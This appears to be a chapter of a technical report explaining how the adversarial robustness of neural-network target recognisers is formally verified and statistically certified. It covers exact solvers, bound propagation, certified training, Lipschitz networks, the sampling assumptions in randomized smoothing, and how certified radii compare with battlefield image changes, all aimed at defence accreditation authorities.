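Each rival label has its own minimum, so a developer can also prove a narrower claim. On a photograph of a bus, a positive minimum for "bus" over "tank" rules out the kind of mistake Senator Gallego warned about, even if some change could still turn "bus" into "truck".

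### Exact answers from a solver

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Both inputs are 1, and an opponent can move each of them by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and the system reports "target" if $y$ exceeds 1.7. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without any change to the inputs, $y = 2 - 0 = 2$, and the system reports "target". The verifier has to establish whether a permitted change can bring $y$ down to 1.7 or below.

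Only the ReLUs make it difficult to find a network's lowest output over a box of inputs. Without them, the network would be a linear function, and its lowest value would lie at a corner of the box that can be found from the signs of the coefficients. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero. The network is linear within any one combination of these modes, but $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations.

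One exact approach uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Let $d = x_1 - x_2$ be the input to the second ReLU and $h$ its output. The verifier describes this ReLU as "either $d \ge 0$ and $h = d$, or $d < 0$ and $h = 0$". It does the same for the other ReLU, then adds the limits on the inputs and the negation of the claim, $y \le 1.7$. If the solver finds values that satisfy all these statements, they give a counterexample, a permitted input that changes the decision. If it shows no such values exist, the claim is proved.

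Mixed-integer programming turns the same choice into arithmetic. It gives the ReLU a switch $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. Since $d$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge d, \qquad h \le 0.2\,a, \qquad h \le d + 0.2\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraints force $h = d$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$. An optimiser then finds the lowest $y$ over all permitted inputs and both values of $a$. The minimum is 1.8, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.9$, so no permitted input can change the decision.

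The first ReLU needs no switch because $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive here. A large network can have thousands of undecided ReLUs, and 30 already give about a billion on/off combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. With every known method, the time needed to solve an NP-complete problem can grow exponentially with its size.

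### Cheaper answers from bounds

A verifier can often avoid computing the exact minimum of $y$. If a quick calculation shows that $y$ never falls below some number greater than 1.7, the proof is complete.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries lower and upper bounds through the network one layer at a time. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLUs, these ranges become 1.8 to 2.2 and 0 to 0.2. The lower bound on the difference is $1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$, which is below 1.7, so the method fails to certify a safe decision. The bound is too low because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same inputs. The first term reaches 1.8 only at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.9$, while the second reaches 0.2 only at $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$.

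Linear bound propagation retains it. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it, and works backwards from the output until only the inputs remain in the expression. For $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2, the tightest line above the ReLU joins the points $(-0.2, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$, so $\text{ReLU}(d) \le 0.5d + 0.1$. Substituting this gives

$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1$$

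The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.9, where it equals 1.7. This is better than 1.6, but the system needs $y$ to exceed 1.7, so linear bounds narrowly fail to prove that the output cannot change.

The mixed-integer constraints give the same line if the switch may take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on $h$ then gives $2h \le d + 0.2$, or $h \le 0.5d + 0.1$. Verification specialists call this a relaxation. It allows some combinations that the real network can never produce, but it makes the problem far easier to solve.

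### Splitting the problem

The remaining error comes from a single undecided ReLU. The verifier can remove it by splitting the region into two parts:

- If $x_1 \le x_2$, the second ReLU returns zero. Then $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 1.8.
- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU passes its input through. Then $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is also at least 1.8.

Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, so $y$ is always at least 1.8 and the decision cannot change. Splitting with plain intervals would not have been enough. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, intervals still give a lower bound of $1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$, because cancelling $x_1$ requires tracking the expressions.

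Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound clears the threshold. Otherwise it splits the region on the sign of an undecided ReLU's input and computes new bounds for both parts. It closes every part whose bound clears the threshold and splits the rest again. Once it has split on every undecided ReLU, the network is linear in each remaining part, and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly.

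A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, so when they failed at 1.7, either the network was unsafe or the bound was too loose. Branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks. With a threshold of 1.85 instead of 1.7, it would have returned the counterexample $x_1 = x_2 = 0.9$, where $y = 1.8$. An accreditation authority can therefore conclude little from a report that "the verifier could not certify this image" unless it knows which kind of verifier the developer used and whether the verifier ran out of time.

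A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run the network on it. The rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reflect this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

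The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. Any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound on an undecided ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The α part adjusts these slopes step by step to raise the bound on the output. The β part uses the constraint that each split adds. Where $d \ge 0$, for example, the verifier can subtract any positive multiple of $d$ from $y$, and the minimum of the result is still a valid lower bound on $y$. The verifier searches for the multiple that gives the highest bound. The worked network needs neither step, because only the line above the ReLU matters and the split resolves the rest. For smaller networks, the tool also uses mixed-integer programming.

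Verifiers of this kind give a yes-or-no result for a region of fixed size. Brau and colleagues point out that a developer can find a radius by running a complete verifier repeatedly and halving the uncertain range each time. In the worked network, a limit of 0.1 passes and a limit of 0.2 fails. Further runs converge on 0.15, where the lowest $y$ is exactly 1.7.

### Training a network for verification

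Verifiers perform poorly on networks that were not designed for verification, even those that resist attacks well. In adversarial training, developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right label for the attacked images. De Palma trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, where the opponent could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network withstood AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, on 41.6 per cent of the test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified none of the first 500.

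Certified training uses the verifier's bounds during training. In the simplest form, the software uses intervals to compute, for each training image, the lowest score that the correct label could have in the permitted region and the highest score that each rival could have. It then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. If the worked network had no second ReLU, $y$ would be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and plain intervals would immediately prove that it is at least 1.8, but the network could not respond to the difference between its inputs. This suggests that training that favours easily bounded networks also favours networks that use less of the image.

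Training with interval bounds has usually produced the best networks, even though they are the loosest bounds. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth, so small adjustments to the weights have erratic effects. Recent methods therefore keep intervals but reduce their influence. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the worst-case loss computed from intervals. This average is not a sound bound, but the certificate is no weaker because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

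The newest methods train the certifiable network, called the student, to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student learns to match the teacher's internal representation of an image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the student learns to match the teacher's final label probabilities instead.

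The table gives results for both, along with older methods that Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) re-tuned under common conditions in *CTBENCH*. All values are percentages, and all networks have the same seven-layer design. The opponent can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. "Attacked" is accuracy under attack.

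| Training method | CIFAR-10 ordinary | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 attacked | TinyImageNet ordinary | TinyImageNet certified | TinyImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Mao and colleagues) | 91.3 | – | – | 48.0 | – | – |
| Adversarial (Melis and colleagues) | 73.6 | about 0 | 42.0 | 46.8 | about 0 | 33.2 |
| Intervals (Mao and colleagues) | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
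| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 55.2 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 28.2 | 31.1 |

On CIFAR-10, certifying about 36 images in 100 lowers ordinary accuracy by some 37 points. Certified accuracy has also barely improved at this setting, and AD-CERT is only half a point ahead of plain interval training, which dates from 2018. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times, and his estimate of its average certified accuracy has a margin of half a point either way, so another round of training could easily change the ranking of the last four rows. There has been more progress on TinyImageNet, where methods with a teacher have recovered most of the lost ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies only 14.1 per cent at 1/255, with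 an ordinary accuracy of 28.6 per cent.

The gap between the certified and attacked columns is small for the certifiable networks. AD-CERT's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images lies between 35.8 and 36.7 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's lies somewhere between about 0 and 42 per cent. The adversarially trained network also classifies 20 more images in every 100 correctly when nobody is attacking. If today's attacks are close to the best possible, it is the better classifier both with and without an attack. The certified network is preferable only if the accrediting authority believes that an enemy could find attacks that push the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy below 36 per cent.

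Certified training also has to happen when the developer builds the recogniser. A programme that already owns one can still use denoised smoothing, but it cannot make the weights easy to verify without retraining. A second certifiably trained network may not be a good backup, since Mao and colleagues found that such networks share many of their mistakes.

### Networks with a built-in sensitivity limit

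Another kind of network needs no separate verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $r$ can never move its output by more than $Lr$. If the developer knows $L$ for the function that computes the scores, the lead of the winning label gives a certified ℓ2 radius directly:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{tank}}(x) - \max_{j \ne \text{tank}} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because two scores can change at once. A change of total length $Lr$ in the scores shrinks the lead the most when it lowers the winner and raises the runner-up by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$ each, for a total of $\sqrt{2}Lr$. With $L = 1$ and scores of 3.1 for "tank" and 2.4 for "truck", the radius is just under 0.5, and one run of the network is enough to compute it.

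This works especially well on the hand-worked network. Its first layer takes the sum and the difference of the inputs, which stretches every change by exactly $\sqrt{2}$. The ReLUs never stretch a change, and the final subtraction stretches it by at most another $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. The output of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 by 0.3. Since there is one score, the factor $\sqrt{2}$ drops out, and the radius is $0.3/2 = 0.15$. The nearest input that changes the decision, $(1, 0.85)$, is exactly that far away. The corners of the opponent's box are 0.141 away, which is within the radius, so this calculation proves the same claim as branch and bound.

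For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but usually one much larger than the true value. If each of seven layers could stretch a change fivefold, $L$ would be 78,125, and even a lead of 10 would give a radius of about 0.0001. To keep $L$ small, most developers use layers whose weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, so the whole network has $L = 1$. They also train for large leads, because even with $L = 1$, tiny leads give certificates that are correct but cover too small a radius to be useful.

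Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose the limit. A developer can add a penalty during training, define the weights by a formula that always satisfies the limit, or use an optimiser that never leaves the set of permitted weights. A penalty brings the weights only close to the limit, so an evaluator who receives a certificate for a network trained this way should ask how the developer established $L$. The design also excludes standard attention layers, the basis of transformers, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

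*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this kind. They mix information across the image by shifting parts of the data sideways, which does not increase the distance between two inputs. On ImageNet, the network with two billion parameters has 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 and 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy. The previous network in the paper's comparison has 14.2 per cent certified and 18.8 per cent ordinary accuracy. A separate network, trained for the much smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), has 41.2 per cent certified and 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy. Going from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.

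Lipschitz designs also exist for the ℓ∞ distance. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than that of any ReLU network in the table. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, its certified accuracy is only 18.2 per cent.

Computing the radius takes one run, so a weapon could do it for every frame its camera records. A large radius doesn't show that a frame is genuine, however, because an image that an opponent has already altered can also have a certificate, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. One of these researchers works for DST Group, Australia's defence research agency.

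### How the guarantee compares with smoothing's

A deterministic certificate has no failure probability $\alpha$. For a certified image, the proof covers every point in the region, and a second evaluator who has the weights can repeat it with a different verifier. The certificate also applies to the network that the weapon runs, without a compute-heavy majority vote that the developer might leave out of the fielded software. Certified accuracy is still an estimate because it depends on which images the developer tested.

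In exchange for a proof, the developer has to accept smaller networks or restricted designs. Sun and colleagues say smoothing became the most widely used probabilistic method because deterministic verification scales poorly to large models. Unlike smoothing, deterministic verification needs the network's weights and has to support every type of layer in the network.

Smoothing also usually certifies larger regions. At ℓ2 radius 1 on ImageNet, Lei and colleagues' smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 51.2 per cent, more than twice that of the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network.

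Comparison with the networks in the table is harder because they use the ℓ∞ distance, which describes a box rather than a ball. A large enough ball can still contain a whole box. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52, so a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of 2 withstands every such change. Lei and colleagues reach that radius on 32.6 per cent of images, compared with 14.1 per cent for CC-Dist at 1/255 on the shrunken photographs. The comparison is rough because the smoothed classifier had sharper pictures, but it suggests that smoothing's lead on large photographs isn't just a product of the distance measure.

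## The sampling assumptions inside probabilistic certificates

Chance affects a developer's robustness figures in three ways. Each smoothing certificate depends on the noise that the tester's computer draws for that image. A few of the thousands of certificates in a submission may be wrong. Certified accuracy also depends on which images the tester chose.

### The noise for one image

A smoothing certificate's usual confidence of 99.9 per cent ($\alpha = 0.001$) refers to the random draw of noise. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that such confidence limits guarantee nothing about any single estimate once it has been computed. The radius for a particular photograph is either right or wrong, and the 99.9 per cent describes the procedure that produced it.

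The true chance of error is often lower than the stated one. The Clopper-Pearson limit is conservative, and if the true $p_A$ is above 0.99993, even the bound from a unanimous vote cannot overstate it. An overstated $p_A$ can still leave the radius correct, because most networks are less fragile than the worst case in the theorem.

The tester's own software produces the noise, so nobody has to guess how it behaves in the field. The sampling assumption can still fail, most simply when a developer draws again. A developer who dislikes a radius, draws another 100,000 copies and reports the better result has had two chances to get a false radius. After 20 attempts, the chance of a false radius could be as high as 2 per cent. Voráček describes the failure probability as a budget that a single test uses up. His alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once, so the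 tester may look at the votes repeatedly and stop at any time. One version updates the limit only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allots $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ of the failure probability to the update at $2^k$ copies. These shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of $\alpha$, and they add up to $\alpha$. An official should therefore ask whether the developer fixed the number of copies in advance or used a sequence like this one.

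Rounding is a less obvious weakness. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers to limited precision. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that receives a certified radius of 1.26 although an input only 0.8 away gets a different label. The proof depends on overlap between the clouds of noisy images around two inputs. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the result, traces of the original value can remain, so clouds that overlap in theory may hardly overlap in practice. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could exploit this to obtain large, false radii on a test set it already knew, and compare this to carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

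Their remedy is to round the noisy images to whole grey levels and draw the rounded noise directly, which requires only a source of fair random bits. On ordinary networks the results barely change. With $\sigma = 0.5$, both the old and new procedures certified 33.8 per cent of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 1. With 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, the time per image rose from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds when the tester reused one set of noise for every image, and to 129 seconds with fresh noise each time. An authority has little reason to accept the older procedure when the safe one can be almost as fast. Rounding can also cause errors in deterministic verifiers, but their developers can allow for them and often do.

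Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires testers to hold an independent test set that they do not share with developers. This helps against deliberate falsification, because a developer who doesn't know the images cannot prepare false certificates for them.

The random numbers can also be bad. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that someone who tampers with a random-number generator can make smoothing report a radius up to 81 times larger than an untampered generator would. The randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, missed the tampering at their default settings, although some caught it on sequences of a million bits. Testing 5,000 numbers for a Gaussian distribution easily caught the attack behind the 81-fold error but missed another that inflated one radius sixfold. Dahiya and colleagues found no single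 test that worked reliably, and they recommend running several tests designed for Gaussian noise on about 100,000 samples.

An authority's easiest precaution is probably to repeat some of the certificates on government computers with a different random number generator. The weapon also depends on its generator, because it draws fresh noise for every label. Testing that generator continuously on board isn't practical, as the NIST suite of randomness tests alone takes hours.

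Some systems need another assumption, about who counts the votes. A vision-language model answers in sentences, so someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give this job to a second model, whose error rate $\epsilon$ must be below one half. If $\underline{q}$ is the lower limit on the share of votes as the second model counts them, the limit on the true share is

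$$\underline{p} = \frac{\underline{q} - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

With $\underline{q} = 0.9$ and an error rate of 5 per cent, this gives 0.94. A developer who doesn't know the error rate can safely use $\underline{q}$ itself, because it is lower. But the proof assumes that the second model is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose it labels a fifth of the "truck" answers "tank" and never makes the opposite error. If only 45 per cent of the answers are really "tank", it will label 56 per cent "tank", and the certificate will be for the wrong label. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI for now, so this problem may not reach an American test programme soon.

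### Thousands of certificates at once

Each certificate depends on its own random draw, so certifying a test set of 10,000 images at $\alpha = 0.001$ may produce up to 10 false certificates on average. If each certificate failed independently with probability 0.001, the chance that none were false would be about 1 in 22,000.

How much false certificates matter depends on the developer's claim. Ten of them among 10,000 images change the certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Because some certificates may be false, Cohen and colleagues call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracy. They give a correction but leave it out of their results because it makes a negligible difference. But if a developer states that none of 10,000 photographs of buses and ambulances can be classified as a tank after a change of ℓ2 size 0.5, a single false certificate could make the statement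 untrue.

The tester can fix this by making each certificate stricter. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all 10,000 certificates together, the tester divides 0.05 by 10,000 and uses $\alpha = 0.000005$ for each image. The table shows the effect with 100,000 copies per image. The last column is for the earlier recogniser, which labels 90,000 of the copies "tank" at $\sigma = 0.5$.

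| α per image | False certificates in 10,000, on average | Ceiling on the radius | Radius with 90,000 "tank" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at most 10 | 3.81σ | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | at most 1 | 3.74σ | 0.631 |
| 0.000005 | at most 0.05 | 3.67σ | 0.629 |

The radius hardly changes because the margin for sampling error grows only with the square root of $\log(1/\alpha)$. Making the failure probability 200 times smaller widens the margin by about a third, and with 100,000 copies the margin was already narrow. An authority can therefore require the stricter setting without hurting an honest developer.

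The division works even when the failures depend on one another, so a tester can still reuse one set of noise for all the images, as Voráček and Hein suggest. With reuse, the average number of failures is still at most 10 in 10,000, but one unlucky set of noise can produce many false certificates at once, while most sets produce none.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single certificate. To use the full form of the radius formula, the tester has to estimate the runner-up's vote share as well as the winner's. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* divides $\alpha$ by the number of labels, which on ImageNet leaves 0.000001 for each. The paper includes a counterexample showing that dividing $\alpha$ by two, for the two leading labels, is not sufficient. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) likewise splits its failure probability across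 all the bounds its certificate needs. A developer who reports the larger radii of the full form should be able to show how the tester divided $\alpha$.

### The choice of test images

Certified accuracy is a proportion that a tester measures on a sample. If the true proportion is $p$ and the tester uses $m$ independent images, the 95 per cent margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

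A certified accuracy of 40 per cent on 500 images, the usual sample on ImageNet, has a margin of about 4 points either way. On 10,000 images the margin is about 1 point. If an authority asks for results by target type, the samples are smaller and the margins wider: 50 images of one vehicle give a margin of about 14 points.

This margin is far larger than any margin from the noise, and it rests on the weakest assumption. The formula treats the test images as independent draws from the images that the weapon will meet. Five hundred frames from ten flights are closer to ten independent observations than to 500, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle under the same sky. If the flights were over desert, the certified accuracy over snow cannot be estimated from their frames, however many there are.

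The Department of Defense wants independent test data to be "operationally representative", but it also wants them to contain examples unlike the training data. Both demands are reasonable, but together they make a single percentage hard to interpret. Suppose a recogniser has a certified accuracy of 70 per cent on 400 desert images and 30 per cent on 100 snow images. The overall figure is 62 per cent. With the numbers of images reversed, it would be 38 per cent for the same recogniser. The manual's possible criteria for adequate testing include measures of how closely a test set matches the operational environment, and an authority needs such a measure to interpret the overall percentage.

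Each certificate applies only around one image, so to say anything about the next image, the developer must still assume that future images resemble past ones. Certificates were supposed to spare the authority that assumption. An enemy who can't alter an image enough to defeat a certificate may instead choose a scene that has none, for example by parking at the edge of a wood at dusk. If certified accuracy is 40 per cent, 60 per cent of the test images already have no certificate.

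Deterministic certificates have the same limitation. Exhaustive proofs for 360 of 1,000 test images leave no doubt about those 360, but extending the result to images in the next operation still requires statistical inference.

### Guarantees against random changes only

Some methods that are also called probabilistic robustness promise less than smoothing does. They assume that the change to the image is random and bound the chance that it alters the label. PROVEN, published by Lily Weng and colleagues in 2019, uses linear bounds like those of CROWN to work out how likely a random change is to break the classification. Because it does not cover the worst case, it can certify larger regions, up to about 3.5 times larger in tests on small images. Quantitative verification estimates the share of permitted inputs that change the label. In scenario methods, the tester draws random changes and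 keeps the worst result. If 6,905 random changes all leave the label alone, the tester can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such changes would alter it.

Conformal methods apply the idea to images, with guarantees that hold at a stated probability for a new image from the same source. Park and colleagues set the safety margin of their fast substitute for smoothing in this way. If the tester allows a 1 per cent error for this step and has 999 calibration images, the margin is the 990th smallest of the 999 overestimates of the radius. If an unlucky draw of noise gives a false radius in ordinary smoothing, repeating the test with new noise will almost certainly correct it, but the substitute will overstate the radius for the same image every time. If its errors are concentrated on vehicles seen from behind, an enemy who discovers this can rely on it.

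Two statements that sound alike therefore mean very different things:

- With 99.9 per cent confidence, no change of size up to 0.5 alters the label.
- With 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 random changes of size up to 0.5 alters the label.

A simple recogniser shows how much they can differ. It receives grey images of 100 by 100 pixels and labels one photograph "tank" unless the sum of all the pixel values rises by at least 2,500 levels, when it returns "truck". Suppose random changes move each of the 10,000 pixels by a whole number of levels from −4 to 4. The increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the sum typically shifts by about 260, and the probability of a rise of 2,500 or more is about 2 in $10^{22}$. A tester could draw a billion random changes without seeing a failure, and every method that assumes random changes could correctly report a failure probability close to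 zero.

An opponent can brighten every pixel by one level. The sum rises by 10,000, and the tank becomes a truck. This uses a quarter of the permitted change, and nobody would notice it. The recogniser's response to each pixel shows the opponent whether to brighten or darken it. In ℓ2 terms, a typical random change has a length of about 258 levels, but only about 2.6 of that is in the harmful direction, and the boundary is 25 levels away. Images with many pixels have so many directions that a random change almost never lines up with a particular one.

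Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its theorem gives a worst-case guarantee. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, or about 128 grey levels per pixel, only 58 per cent of the noisy copies of this photograph keep the label "tank". The certified radius is 0.098, or 25 grey levels, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is exact for any classifier with a single flat boundary. The one-level brightening has an ℓ2 size of 100 grey levels, so it lies outside the certified radius, but the authority can infer from the small radius that such a change may exist.

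### What an average still tells an authority

Averaging over random changes is defensible because an enemy rarely controls everything. For sensor noise, compression errors or haze, a bound on the probability of failure under random changes gives the Department of Defense the likelihood it asks for, provided that the tester's random changes resemble the real disturbances. Such a bound belongs with the evidence on safety and reliability.

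A poor result also counts against a recogniser regardless of the enemy's abilities. If 1 random change in 1,000 alters the label, an opponent who knows nothing about the network needs only about 1,000 tries on a copy of it. Low failure rates are much less informative, as the brightness example shows.

Certified accuracy is stronger evidence than either, because it combines the worst case over changes with an average over images. It suits cases where the enemy chooses the change but not the scene. An army that paints its vehicles in advance, for example, doesn't know from what angle, at what range or in what light a drone will see them. If the test images resemble those encounters, a certified accuracy of 40 per cent means that the recogniser will label at least about 40 per cent of them correctly, whatever change the enemy makes within the certified radius. The claim fails to the extent that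 the enemy can also choose the scene.

An authority can adjust for this by listing the conditions that an enemy controls, such as terrain, time of day and partial cover, and asking for a separate certified accuracy in each. It should then rely on the lowest figure instead of the overall one. This requires a larger test set, since ten conditions with a margin of 4 points in each need about 5,000 independent images in total. The adjustment does not cover conditions missing from the list.

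Averages are also useful for choosing between two recognisers, because some of the sampling error cancels when both are tested on the same images. Suppose one certifies 225 of 500 images and the other 200. The margin of about 4 points on each rate is too wide to separate 45 from 40 per cent, but comparing the results image by image can reveal a difference. If the first alone certifies 35 images and the second alone certifies 10, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons between equally good recognisers. The authority can then prefer the first with some confidence for operations like the test.

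## How large certified radii are next to battlefield changes to an image

The guarantee for vehicles painted in advance holds only if the paint changes the image by less than the certified radius. Papers on smoothing usually report radii from 0.5 to 3. Whether the change from a coat of paint is that small depends on image size and pixel scale.

### From a radius to a visible change

A standard ImageNet picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The square root of that number is about 388. If a change moves $k$ values by the same amount $a$, its ℓ2 size is

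$$\|\delta\|_2 = a\sqrt{k}$$

For a change of size 1 spread over the whole picture, $a = 1/388$, or about 0.0026. Multiplying by 255 converts this to grey levels, so a radius of 1 covers a uniform brightening of about 0.66 of a grey level, and a radius of 3 covers slightly less than two levels.

The table applies the same formula to other changes.

| Change to the image | Values altered | Square root | Amount per value | ℓ2 size |
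|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 150,528 | 388 | 0.0011 | 0.44 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Whole image shifted by 8 grey levels | 150,528 | 388 | 0.031 | 12 |
| Patch on 1% of the image, changed by half the range | 1,505 | 38.8 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Vehicle of 60 by 30 pixels, repainted by 0.3 | 5,400 | 73.5 | 0.3 | 22 |
| Whole image brightened by a tenth of the range | 150,528 | 388 | 0.1 | 39 |

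The first row is the rounding error from a camera storing each value as one of 256 grey levels. The error is at most half a level, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is $1/\sqrt{12}$ of a level, or 0.0011. A radius of 0.5 is hardly larger than this rounding error over the whole picture.

The changes in the last three rows are 6 to 13 times as large as a radius of 3. If an opponent alters only the vehicle, a radius of 3 allows a change of $3/73.5 = 0.041$ per value, or about 10 grey levels. A film of dust might fit within that, but new paint would not.

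These sizes depend on the framing. Many systems find a vehicle first, then pass an enlarged crop to the recogniser. If the vehicle fills half of the crop, a repaint that changes each value by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 82. For a distant vehicle of 12 by 6 pixels the size is only 4.4, but a recogniser has little chance of identifying a vehicle that small under heavy noise. The developer's case is stronger when the new paint closely matches the old tone. At 0.1 per value, repainting the 60-by-30 vehicle has a size of 7.3, which is still more than twice the largest usual radius. However, a change outside the radius does not necessarily fool the recogniser.

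### When the opponent's change does not match the certificate's distance

A certificate uses one distance, and the opponent may work within the limits of another. Cullen and colleagues prove a rule for converting between them. Suppose that a certificate covers every change of ℓp size up to $r_p$, where $p$ is 2 for the ℓ2 distance and infinite for the ℓ∞ distance. Against an opponent whose changes have a limited ℓq size, the guarantee reaches only to

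$$r_q = \min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\; 1\right) r_p$$

where $d$ is the number of values. With an ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ opponent, the factor is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/388 here. The opponent's permitted changes form a box, and the ball has to reach the corners of the box, where every value changes at once. This is the conversion that gave 0.66 of a grey level.

In the opposite direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, the conversion factor is 1, which can be just as awkward. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8 grey levels covers brightening the entire picture by 8 levels, a change with an ℓ2 size of 12. It does not cover changing a single value by 9 levels, which has an ℓ2 size of only 0.035, so one faulty pixel on the sensor can take the image outside the certified region.

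A radius can also look large when it is measured in an unfamiliar distance. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, certified 39 per cent of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values, so a change of this size can move four of an image's 150,528 values from minimum to maximum, or raise all of them by 0.007 of a grey level.

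Some ordinary changes are large by all these distance measures. If the 60-by-30 vehicle differs from the ground by half the range, moving it one pixel sideways alters a strip 30 pixels high at each end, which changes 180 values and gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.7. Cullen and colleagues name rotation and translation as attacks that the usual threat models are unlikely to cover. The next section covers certificates built for such movements and for patches.

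### Why a larger ball is not the answer

No method would let a developer certify a radius of 22, enough to cover the repainted vehicle, around every target. Two photographs of the same field might differ only in 60 by 30 pixels, where one shows a tank and the other a truck. If those pixels typically differ by 0.3, the photographs are 22 apart. A recogniser that labels both correctly cannot have a certified radius of 22 around each, because the two balls would overlap and an image in the overlap would need both labels. The two radii can add up to at most 22, so at least one is 11 or less.

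An ℓ2 ball contains every change to an image up to a given size, whether it comes from a coat of paint or a different vehicle. A recogniser with a certified radius of 22 around the tank photograph would have to label the truck a tank. An authority that wants protection against paint therefore needs a certificate whose threat model describes the changes paint makes to an image.

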